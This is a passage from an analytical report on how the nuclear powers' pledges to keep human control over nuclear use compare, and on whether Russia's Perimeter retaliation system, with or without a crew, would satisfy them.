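Korobushin's testimony is the main obstacle to the simple reading. Taken literally, it means that the sensors could fire the rockets once a leader had switched the system on. He may have been careless or exaggerating, and his other mistakes make that easier to believe, but he was a senior officer in the relevant branch of the armed forces, speaking to an interviewer who was asking about this question specifically. The Soviet Union may have installed an automatic mode and kept it blocked in peacetime, as Kataev's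 account suggests. Surikov might not have heard about it if another team had done the work.

The testimony that Perimeter had a crew is still stronger, because Yarynich, Blair and Hoffman all describe one and Yarynich helped to develop the system. So Perimeter was probably not a dead hand, even if the crew had little to decide. Danilevich once said of nuclear war in general that "you might not find the man who will press that button". A crew could refuse to launch even if its instructions left it no choice, which would not have been possible with Surikov's trigger.

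Of the four grades of cost, the crewless trigger belongs in the one for designs that officials studied and rejected. It came close to being a funded plan, because a state institute did the design work and a party secretary approved it, but no witness mentioned a production order, a contract or a budget for building it. If Korobushin's words were literally true, the trigger would belong in the highest grade, and a promise of human control would have required Moscow to disconnect a working system.

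Even if the trigger was rejected, it would have been easier to revive than most rejected designs, because the Soviet Union already had the sensors, the command rockets and the receivers in its silos. Engineers would mainly have had to connect the sensors to the rockets' launch equipment, so that the rockets could launch without the officers in the bunker. By promising never to do this, the Soviet Union would have given up an option that the General Staff did not want but that its successors could have added at fairly little expense.

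## What have the United States, Britain, France and China promised?

The United States, Britain, France and China have made their pledges publicly, in eight main texts between June 2022 and May 2026, whereas the Soviet military apparently rejected the crewless trigger in secret. One text is an American statute and the rest are political statements. All eight call for some human role, but some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warning before it and the launch order after it.

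### The wordings of 2022

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed such a promise before any of the four governments made one. In January 2021 it recommended that the key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. It also wanted Washington to talk to Russia and China about the effect of AI on crises.

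Britain made the first promise in June 2022. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and urged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The word "political" suggests that control belongs to the elected government, not just to an officer in the chain of command. The UK Defence Journal reports that Lord Coaker, a defence minister, later confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. He also confirmed that research on AI was continuing, but declined to discuss the command system in detail.

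The British promise holds "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the ministry remains free to use AI in those systems. For example, a program that sorted warning data or compared options for the Prime Minister would not break the promise. The strategy warns that AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but also suggests that it could make miscalculation less likely by allowing more complex modelling and better-informed decisions.

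*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) is a joint working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, dated 29 July, three days before the NPT Review Conference opened in New York. In it, the three states promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use. This wording is much broader than the British one. "Informing" covers the detection of an attack and the advice that reaches the leader, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the launch. The paper doesn't separately require that a human make the decision, but it calls the decision "sovereign", which presumably means that a government makes it. The paper doesn't mention AI, so the promise applies to any machine, old or new.

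The United States, Britain and France did not define "critical" in their promise, so each can decide for itself which actions count. "Involvement" might mean no more than an officer watching a screen. The three governments evidently saw no conflict between their promise and the automated early-warning systems they already had.

The three governments introduced the promise with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were not changing anything. The phrase doesn't prove that they gave nothing up, because a government could claim continuity to make a new limit look painless. But several neighbouring items in the paper also describe existing practice, such as not targeting nuclear weapons at any other state's territory. The three governments seem to have been listing what they already did and inviting others to match it.

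The United States, Britain and France also used the paper to draw a contrast with Russia. Its first paragraph condemns the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's "reckless nuclear actions". Russia and China were therefore unlikely to endorse the paper's wording on human control, regardless of their views on the principle.

In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the promise, with some changes, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The United States would "in all cases" keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Being in the loop is a stricter standard than involvement, but it is an odd one for "informing", because a satellite detects the heat of a missile whether or not anyone approves. The human can only be in the loop when someone decides what the signal means and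 whether to pass it on.

The pledge ends a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised use. Just before it, the Pentagon explains that it keeps the ability to launch while under attack but does not depend on it, because American forces are meant to withstand a first strike. Neither the pledge nor the three-power paper mentions AI.

### The nuclear clause in 2023 and 2024

The State Department then tried to get states beyond the three Western powers to accept the wording. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, voluntary guidelines that any state can endorse. The original draft contained the clause from the three-power paper almost word for word, with "should maintain" in place of "will maintain", but the current version omits it. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, described the change in a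 July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

Kimball does not say why the clause was dropped. It was poorly suited to a declaration for dozens of states, because most of them have no nuclear weapons to control. Some states may also have disliked a sentence that treated nuclear use as an ordinary sovereign decision.

A later document gives the second guess some support. In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the summit's Blueprint for Action repeated the clause. The Blueprint (REAIM 2024) kept the three-power wording intact but added that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition looks like a concession to states that want nuclear weapons abolished and did not want to seem to approve of their use under any kind of control.

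The Seoul Blueprint was the first document about AI since the State Department's draft to include the 2022 wording. Its promise is weaker than the original, in which three governments wrote "we will maintain". The Blueprint invites states to stress that maintaining human control is "especially crucial", so a state that endorses it agrees that the principle matters without quite promising to follow it. Lee (2024), in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, also notes that the document isn't legally binding.

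*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 61 of the more than 90 states represented at the ministerial meeting supported the text. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among them, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China took part in the ministerial session but did not support the text.

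### From Seoul to Lima

American officials had been pressing China on this for some time. In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the National Security Council, said that all countries should commit to keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that the White House had also disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment. Experts told GZERO that China had indicated at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so officially and directly about nuclear weapons.

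On 16 November 2024, a little over two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

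The Lima statement is much narrower than the 2022 wording. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out, so machines could handle those actions without human control and neither leader would have broken his word. Biden and Xi also affirmed the need for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. They did not sign anything, and each government put the sentence into its own account of the meeting.

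The missing words would matter if a president who feared a decapitating strike switched on a system that launches missiles when its sensors register nuclear explosions and its links to the capital go dead. If the system then launched, the president's successors could claim that a human had controlled the decision, because the president made it when he switched the system on. Someone else could reply that the real decision came when the missiles launched, and that no human made it. Both readings fit the Lima wording, but the launch would violate the 2022 wording, because sensors alone would have supplied the information and machines alone would have carried out the launch.

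Newspapers made the statement sound more specific than it was. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) said that people and not AI should decide on nuclear use. The original sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although it comes in a passage about the risks of AI, and Sullivan said it concerned the point where AI and nuclear doctrine meet. The newspapers therefore had its purpose right, but read alone, the sentence also rules out letting an older computer without AI decide to launch.

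One can only infer why China accepted in Lima what it had declined in Seoul, but the narrower wording is one likely reason. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China said it was improving its early warning, its command and control and its capacity for "rapid response", according to the excerpts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A promise about every action critical to informing a decision would apply to those systems, but the Lima promise covers only the decision itself.

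The setting may have mattered as much. In Seoul, China would have been endorsing a formula that three Western nuclear powers had written for a paper attacking Russia. In Lima, China and the United States chose the wording themselves. China also generally objects to Western ideas about reducing nuclear risk. In the white paper, it argues that no such measure suits every nuclear state, and that states should begin by giving up the first use of nuclear weapons, as China says it has done. But the Seoul Blueprint has twenty numbered paragraphs, and China may have objected to one unrelated to nuclear weapons. China had endorsed the outcome of the first REAIM summit in 2023, so it was not boycotting the series.

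China has never accepted the wording it declined, so it moved less far than the dates suggest. It does not seem to have been eager in Lima either. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant Beijing, and notes that the line on nuclear weapons came in the last sentence of the main part of the Chinese readout. Still, China had avoided any direct official statement on human control of nuclear weapons until Lima, and afterwards it had one in the name of its president.

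Sullivan said neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and he did not present the agreement as a sacrifice by either side. He called human control over the decision a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". Free Malaysia Today reported his remarks in *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

### A statute, a white paper and a national report

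Congress wrote a version of the principle into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association quotes it. This is the only one of the eight texts with the force of law, but Congress used the word "should", which states a policy more than it forbids an act.

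The section keeps a human in the loop for carrying out the President's order, a step that the Lima statement leaves out. The quoted words do not cover the warning or advice that the President receives. The section is also about AI in particular, so it would not obviously apply to a trigger made of sensors and ordinary relays, even though such a trigger could launch missiles with no human action.

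China published its white paper on 27 November 2025, a year after the Lima statement. The passage on military AI calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems remain under human control. This is hard to read as a firmer version of the Lima statement, because it refers to weapons in general and its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions. Those might not include a launch that the leadership had authorised in advance and a machine then carried out.

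The white paper's nuclear section is more specific about who is in charge. It describes Chinese nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting in strict compliance with the orders of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces. This implies that people give the orders, but it describes how the system works and does not promise that China will keep it that way.

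The most recent promise is in the national report that the Trump administration submitted in May 2026 for the NPT Review Conference. In it, the United States undertook to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The report kept the phrase "in all cases" from 2022 but dropped "all actions critical to". It is unclear whether the cut strengthens or weakens the promise. Officials can no longer exempt an action by saying it isn't "critical", but without "all actions", one person somewhere in the process might be enough. The administration may have cut the words only to shorten a long sentence.

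The Trump administration's decision to renew the pledge at all is more revealing than its edit to the wording. According to Kimball, diplomacy on the 2023 declaration had stalled under Trump, whose administration wanted the military to adopt AI and autonomous weapons faster. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission because it helped to analyse vast streams of data. Two months later the administration promised to keep a human in the loop for informing the President. It must have thought that this promise was compatible with the command's use of AI, which it is if a person checks what the software produces before it reaches the President.

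### The wordings compared

The table divides nuclear retaliation into detection, decision and transmission, with the launch itself counted under transmission.

| Text | Whose control | Acts covered | AI named? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Political leaders | Not specified, but at least the decision | Yes | Unilateral |
| 2022 three-power paper | Humans, for "sovereign" decisions | Detection and transmission; decision implied | No | Joint, three states |
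| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop, for the President's decisions | Detection and transmission; decision implied | Not in the pledge | Unilateral |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | Humans, for "sovereign" decisions | Detection and transmission; decision implied | Yes | Joint, 61 states |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Humans | Decision only | Only in the surrounding text | Joint, two leaders |
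| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Humans carrying out the President's decisions | Transmission; decision implied | Yes | US law |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Human beings" | Not specified | In the surrounding text | Unilateral |
| US national report, May 2026 | A human in the loop, for the President's decisions | Detection and transmission; decision implied | Not in the pledge | Unilateral |

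The United States has made the most and the broadest promises, while China has joined only the narrowest joint text. France has no wording of its own in the table because it relies on the two joint texts it supports. Its national report for the 2026 conference refers to the 2022 commitment under the heading of control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. Its National Strategic Review of July 2025, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, makes nuclear use the sole responsibility of the President of the Republic. As in Britain, this identifies who decides but doesn't explain how warnings reach him or how his order reaches the submarines.

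Most of the texts cover the steps around the decision in more detail than the decision itself. In the American texts, this is because the president has sole authority to order a launch, so the drafters could assume a human decision and concentrate on protecting it. That assumption holds as long as a president is alive to decide. None of the eight texts specifies what should happen if a decapitating strike kills everyone with the authority to order a launch. The 2022 wording seems to forbid a machine from acting on a dead leader's earlier instructions, but only by implication.

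India and Pakistan have made similar statements. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan supported the principle in a submission to the UN and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

### No common text in 2026

The nuclear clause was absent again from the outcome document of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The document, Pathways to Action, does not mention nuclear weapons. Its closest passage is a general statement that AI systems which support decisions should not replace human judgement. But it builds on the Seoul Blueprint and invites states to put the Blueprint's principles into practice, so the states behind it did not repudiate the clause.

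The document also attracted fewer states. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China.

In September 2025, a commission set up by the REAIM process recommended that states conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over the authorisation of nuclear use. The summit did not take this up. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. It notes that none of them voted for Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's 2025 text on AI in nuclear command and control. This explains the resistance to a binding agreement better than it explains the missing clause, since Britain, France and Pakistan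 had accepted the clause in Seoul seventeen months earlier. They may have seen no need to repeat it, or the hosts may have left it out in the hope of attracting more support, though support did not increase.

The NPT Review Conference offered another chance. It ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), the conference bulletin of the women's peace organisation WILPF. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty were members, and by then each, including Russia, had made some statement about human control. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) had proposed a joint declaration by the five and described it as achievable because they had already made such statements separately or in small groups.

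The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Kimball blames the five for stripping the draft of any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The failure left the five with separate statements on human control and no common wording, though the conference did not fail over that issue. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association described their position as a "broad but loose consensus". It found no agreed definition of the terms, no agreed limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

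## Would Perimeter break these promises, and has Russia stayed out of them?

With officers in its bunker, Perimeter would probably satisfy the narrowest of the human-control pledges but would be hard to reconcile with the broader ones. The crewless design that Marshal Akhromeyev rejected would break most of them. None of these texts binds Russia, which did not join the 2022 three-power paper, the Seoul Blueprint or the Lima statement. In March 2026, however, Russia published its own human-control statement, whose wording a crewed Perimeter could just about meet.

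### The wordings applied to two designs

The table compares Perimeter as Yarynich described it, where officers in a bunker must fire the command rockets, with Surikov's design, where sensors would have fired them without a crew. It assumes that a leader would first have had to switch Surikov's system on, as Kataev said, because that gives the design its best chance of complying with the promises. The quotations come from texts the Arms Control Association has collected.

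| Wording | Perimeter with its crew | Crewless design |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Probably meets it | Breaks it, unless switching on counts as the decision |
| 2022 three-power paper and Seoul Blueprint: actions "informing" decisions | Doubtful | Breaks it |
| The same two texts: actions "executing" decisions | Doubtful | Breaks it |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022: human in the loop for "decisions by the President" | Unclear once the president is dead | Breaks it |
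| UK defence AI strategy: "human political control", "at all times" | Unclear once the leaders are dead | Probably breaks it |
| Section 1638: "positive human actions", where AI is in use | Meets it, if it applies at all | Breaks it only if the trigger uses AI |
| Chinese white paper: "ultimate responsibility" | Meets it | Arguably meets it |

Whether Perimeter would break the Lima promise depends on how much freedom the officers have. In Hoffman's account, they must decide whether to launch, so humans control the decision. The Lima wording doesn't require those humans to be presidents or even generals. In Blair's account, the officers only carry out set procedures. A lawyer could still argue that the system keeps the promise, because a person must act before any rocket flies, but the officers would be completing a choice their leader made before he died.

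The crewless design is consistent with these promises only if switching it on counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons. That interpretation is strained, because a leader who has decided to retaliate can give the order, and needs the switch only if he hasn't decided.

It is harder for the crewed system to meet the "informing" part of the promise. Sensors and other equipment alone establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and that the General Staff is silent. Relying on sensors can't be a breach in itself, since the United States, Britain and France made their promise while using automated early warning. But an American duty officer can compare satellite data with radar data and talk to other people before the warning reaches the president. Officers deep underground, with dead lines to Moscow, have few ways to check what their instruments show. They are involved, but it is doubtful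 that they control the information. In the crewless design, the data would pass from one machine to another without any person seeing it.

Perimeter may break the promise on "executing". The bunker crew takes one essential step when it fires the command rockets, but a missile can then leave its silo without its own duty officers. The promise covers "all actions critical" to carrying out the decision, and it is hard to think of a more critical action than launching the missile. One could still argue that the bunker crew controls everything that follows, much as a general controls an attack he has ordered. Russia could remove the doubt by making silo crews confirm the order, but it would then lose the ability, demonstrated in the November 1984 exercise, to launch from silos whose crews were dead, cut off or unwilling. This clause was easier for Washington to write because an American silo missile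 already needs its crew.

The American wording covers only the president's decisions. If the president has authorised retaliation in advance, the bunker officers are carrying out his decision and a human is in the loop. If they are free to refuse, the decision is arguably theirs, and the American wording doesn't cover it. Giving the crew more freedom therefore makes Perimeter fit the Lima wording better but the American wording worse. The American pledge also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. A bunker crew could hardly keep this part, because once the rockets are broadcasting, missiles launch without further human action and nobody can recall them.

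Britain's promise of "political control" raises the same difficulty, since Perimeter's duty officers aren't politicians. But British prime ministers leave letters for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed, so the British government presumably believes that a dead leader's instructions can count as political control. By that standard, a Russian president's advance authorisation would count too. This argument is weaker for the crewless design, because Britain promised "human" control "at all times", and no human would be in control after the attack.

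Section 1638 is only about AI, so it might not cover the crewless trigger of the 1980s. If a later version of Perimeter used AI, the bunker crew's action would still be a positive human action, but the crewless design would have none. The Chinese white paper is the easiest text for a dead hand to satisfy, because a leader can bear ultimate responsibility for a machine he switched on, and its launch wouldn't be unauthorised.

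### Is Perimeter still on duty?

In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, a Romanian press account, quotes him as saying that if Russia had to retaliate and couldn't get the order to some of its launchers, Perimeter's rockets could deliver it. His description implies that somebody has already given the order, but he didn't say who would give it if the leaders were dead.

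Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been chief of staff of the same force, was less confident in 2018. He said Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned ground-launched missiles of the Pershing II's range. Such missiles would give a leader less time to switch Perimeter on, and fewer Russian missiles might survive to receive the order.

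In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, brought up the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. Medvedev doesn't command the nuclear forces, and his post contained no technical information, but he evidently thought the system's reputation made a good threat. A system believed to retaliate automatically is more frightening than one known to depend on three officers in a bunker, so Moscow might weaken the threat by publicly explaining the officers' role.

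The newest evidence comes from stories that the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center published in late September 2026 about a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Russia has significantly expanded and modernised the post in recent years, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Esina (2026) explains in *Russia has modernised the “Perimeter” retaliatory nuclear strike system*, an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, that the journalists worked partly from Russian procurement records. Between 2018 and 2024, large quantities of building materials went to a site listed in the records as "object 1335".

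Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist who co-wrote *The Finger on the Button*, told the reporters that the site is a command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces and contains Perimeter's control system. He thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, connected the work with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. The recorded purchases end in 2024, and the United States first attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so the bombing can't have prompted those purchases, though it may have given Russia a reason to continue.

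Pavel Podvig told The Insider that Russia had never deactivated the system, though some coverage described all this as a reactivation. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) also writes that people call it the Dead Hand or Perimeter "not quite correctly". This agrees with the specialists who use "Perimeter" only for the command rockets and their control post. Kosvinsky Kamen may serve a larger command network in which the rockets are one channel.

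Building materials show that Russia values the bunker, but they don't show whether officers there must still act before the rockets launch. Russian newspapers tend to omit the officers. Esina calls Perimeter a system of automatic retaliation. *What is the "Dead Hand" ("Perimeter") system and how does it work*, an explainer from the Russian business news outlet RBC, describes missiles launching automatically once every staffed command post is out of action. RBC draws partly on the 1993 *New York Times* article based on Blair's research, so it is not independent evidence of automation. Podvig, who has studied these forces for decades, has said that a launch still requires human input. His view is more credible, though he too depends on what Russian officials and veterans have chosen to disclose.

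### Russia's own words on human control

Russia had put in writing who decides to use nuclear weapons before it made any statement about humans and machines. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the 2024 version of the Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence, the official document on when Russia might use nuclear weapons. Paragraph 20 reserves the decision for the president, and another paragraph makes centralised command a principle of deterrence. A dead hand would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 20, but the Fundamentals don't address automation.

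In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged Russia and China to match the American, British and French commitment. China partly did so in Lima six months later. Russia made no such statement until 2026.

Russia did comment on human control of weapons in general, in response to General Assembly Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. The Arms Control Association dates the comment to December 2024. Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. But it didn't want international agreements to use phrases such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or "forms and degree of human involvement", because it said international law doesn't clearly define them. It proposed several methods of control instead.

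Russia made the nuclear statement in its national report for the NPT Review Conference. Moscow published an advance version on 2 March 2026, according to Nikolai Sokov's commentary in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an essay on the report, quotes the passage. After recalling that the president decides on nuclear use, Russia states that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". It adds that this approach "remains an absolute constant" as technology advances.

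The essay calls the statement good news about AI and says its author had not seen one like it from Russia before. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to older machines. It also describes present practice. With the phrase about an absolute constant, Russia in effect claims that nothing has changed, so by its own account it gave nothing up. The three Western powers made much the same claim in 2022, when they called their promise consistent with long-standing policy.

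Russia's wording covers more than Lima's, since "the field of nuclear weapons" could include warning and launch as well as the decision. Its standard is looser than the 2022 paper's, because human involvement can be decisive without being present at every critical step. The involvement of an officer who can refuse to fire the command rockets is decisive, even if machines do everything before and after. The crewless design would fail this standard, unless the judgement of a leader who pressed a switch before the attack is enough.

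The commitment wasn't prominent in Russian diplomacy that spring. Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy department director at the foreign ministry, told the UN Disarmament Commission on 13 April that human control was an important way to make sure weapons with AI comply with international law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" (Vorontsov, 2026). He saw no convincing case for new limits or bans. He also argued that such weapons could reduce the harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental state, or moral and religious attitudes.

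His argument was about sparing civilians, and he didn't apply it to nuclear forces. It is still in some tension with the national report. In a bunker, an officer's moral attitudes might be the only thing that prevents a launch, and "human judgment" would mean little if it excluded them.

Andrey Belousov, who led the Russian delegation at the Review Conference, referred delegates to the national report for details of Russian policy. But he didn't mention human control in his general-debate speech on 29 April (Belousov 2026) or in his 5 May speech on nuclear disarmament (Belousov 2026), where it would have been an easy point to make against critics of the nuclear powers.

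### Strict control by leaders who may be dead

Russia's claim that its highest leaders keep strict control is hard to reconcile with a system meant to work after their deaths. The claim is plausible under normal command, and even with Perimeter, the leaders must first switch the system on and release part of the codes.

After a successful decapitating strike, the leaders can exercise control only through decisions they made earlier. If Russia counts the president's advance authorisation as his decision, a launch from the bunker would be consistent with paragraph 20 of the Fundamentals. The president would have decided to retaliate if certain conditions were met, and the officers would judge whether they had been.

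Russia may therefore be able to defend each half of its statement, though for different people at different times. The highest leaders exercise control before the attack, when they don't yet know what will happen, and officers far below them exercise judgement afterwards. The highest leadership exercises both control and judgement at the same time only when a living president orders the strike.

Whether Perimeter breaks this promise may depend partly on how one reads the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean either control or oversight. *Messages from Moscow* translates the phrase as "strict control", while the machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses has "strict oversight". Leaders can oversee a system by approving its design, crews and rules, which doesn't require them to be alive at launch.

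Another statement in the national report is harder to reconcile with Perimeter. To reassure other states about the nuclear weapons it has stationed in Belarus, Russia says that control over its weapons is centralised "in all cases" and "is not transferred to anyone", according to *Messages from Moscow*. The statement is about transfers to foreign governments, which the NPT forbids, and not about transfers to Russian officers. Taken literally, though, it is false if Perimeter works as Yarynich described, because the system is designed to transfer launch authority to a few officers if the central leadership is destroyed.

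The Fundamentals don't say what happens if the president is dead. The omission may be deliberate, because one of their principles is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Russia also wants adversaries to regard retaliation as inevitable, and the text says its forces must be able to retaliate "under any circumstances". Perimeter supports that claim whether or not Russia explains how it works. But Russia might use nuclear weapons before Perimeter was needed, because the president may consider using them in response to an attack that would disrupt a nuclear response. An attack on a bunker such as Kosvinsky Kamen, even with conventional bombs, could meet that condition while the president was still alive.

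### Why Russia stayed out of the joint texts

The simplest explanation is that Russia wants to keep Perimeter. It has kept the system on duty for decades and apparently spent years enlarging the command post, so it would lose something by making a promise that required it to disconnect any part. The 2022 wording might require that, because the launch from the silos is automatic. Russia's choice of "decisive" involvement in 2026 also fits, since the word allows automation that "all actions critical" might rule out.

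But Perimeter gives Russia little reason to reject the Lima wording, because a crewed system would probably meet it. In Seoul, China also declined to support the 2022 wording, although it isn't known to have anything like Perimeter, so other objections were evidently enough to keep a nuclear power out.

Bad relations with the West better explain Russia's absence from the joint texts. On 3 January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its leader joined those of the other four powers in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Belousov claims that Russia initiated the statement. By July the three Western powers were making their human-control promise in a paper that attacked Russia, so Moscow could hardly have signed it. In May 2026 Belousov called relations among the nuclear powers "deplorable" and said no model for reducing nuclear danger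 could work until the causes of conflict had been removed. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia also ruled out taking risk-reduction measures through the group of five.

The collapse in relations doesn't explain why Russia waited until 2026 to make a statement alone, since that didn't require Western cooperation. Dean's appeal may have made a statement harder, because answering it in 2024 would have looked like a concession to Washington. Relations had not recovered when Russia made its statement, so hostility can't have been an obstacle to the principle itself.

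Russia does object to Western vocabulary, but only to a limited extent. It refused to accept "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in international agreements, then used "human involvement and judgment" in its own national report. It seems to object much less to the words themselves than to the possibility that other governments or courts could later decide what they mean. The Lima sentence contains none of the phrases Russia listed, so vocabulary would be a weak reason to refuse it.

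Russia also prefers to speak for itself, or to work on texts that it writes or can block. The Arms Control Association describes Russia's approach to military AI as generally unilateral, and the national report fits that description. Vorontsov did want to continue talks on autonomous weapons in a group of government experts, and to discuss military AI in the Disarmament Commission, where decisions require consensus. He also promoted a Russian-Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space. But he called the REAIM summits "destructive" because a narrow circle of countries writes standards there and then offers them to everyone else as finished solutions.

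This preference explains more of the record than the alternatives do. Russia couldn't have blocked the Seoul Blueprint, had no part in writing the three-power paper, and opposed Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly could adopt without Russia's consent. The Lima meeting is weak evidence either way, because it was between the American and Chinese presidents. The preference also explains why Russia could commit itself to human judgement in a national report while telling the Disarmament Commission that each state should choose its own methods of control.

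Still, a government that wanted to protect Perimeter would also have good reason to insist on writing its own text, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A proposal from all five nuclear powers to adopt the Lima sentence would help distinguish them. Because Perimeter has a human crew, Russia should be able to accept that sentence, and a refusal would point to politics. If Russia accepted it but objected to "informing and executing", Perimeter's automatic parts would become a much stronger explanation.

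## Did the four pledging states ever plan to automate retaliation?

No public document shows that the United States, Britain, France or China ever funded a system to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision after an attack. The plans they have made public for retaliating if an enemy kills their leaders depend on people, often officers acting on instructions a leader gave in advance. The closest thing to an American dead hand is a 2019 proposal by two defence academics, and senior officers have publicly rejected the idea. A North Korean law promises an "automatic" strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system, but "automatic" there probably means a standing order.

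### American commanders with advance authority

Dwight Eisenhower began to pre-delegate authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, when he approved instructions for using them in the air defence of American territory. He later supported broader instructions for attacks that left no time, or no way, to reach higher authority. The National Security Archive gives the example of a Soviet missile launch against the United States when nobody can reach the president. Eisenhower approved such instructions for his top commanders in late 1959. The public first saw documentary proof almost four decades later, in the National Security Archive's *FIRST DOCUMENTED EVIDENCE THAT U.S. PRESIDENTS PREDELEGATED NUCLEAR WEAPONS RELEASE AUTHORITY* (1998).

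The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent detailed instructions to each command. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains those for Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles. One passage sets two conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States must have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs must be impossible. The government still withholds the rest of the sentence, which presumably covers what the commander could do next.

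Perimeter's equipment checked for nearly the same two conditions, nuclear explosions and a dead link to the General Staff. In the American arrangement, officers had to confirm both conditions themselves, and a commander then had to decide whether to use his authority. The parallel instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. That left a way to recall aircraft launched by mistake, though not missiles.

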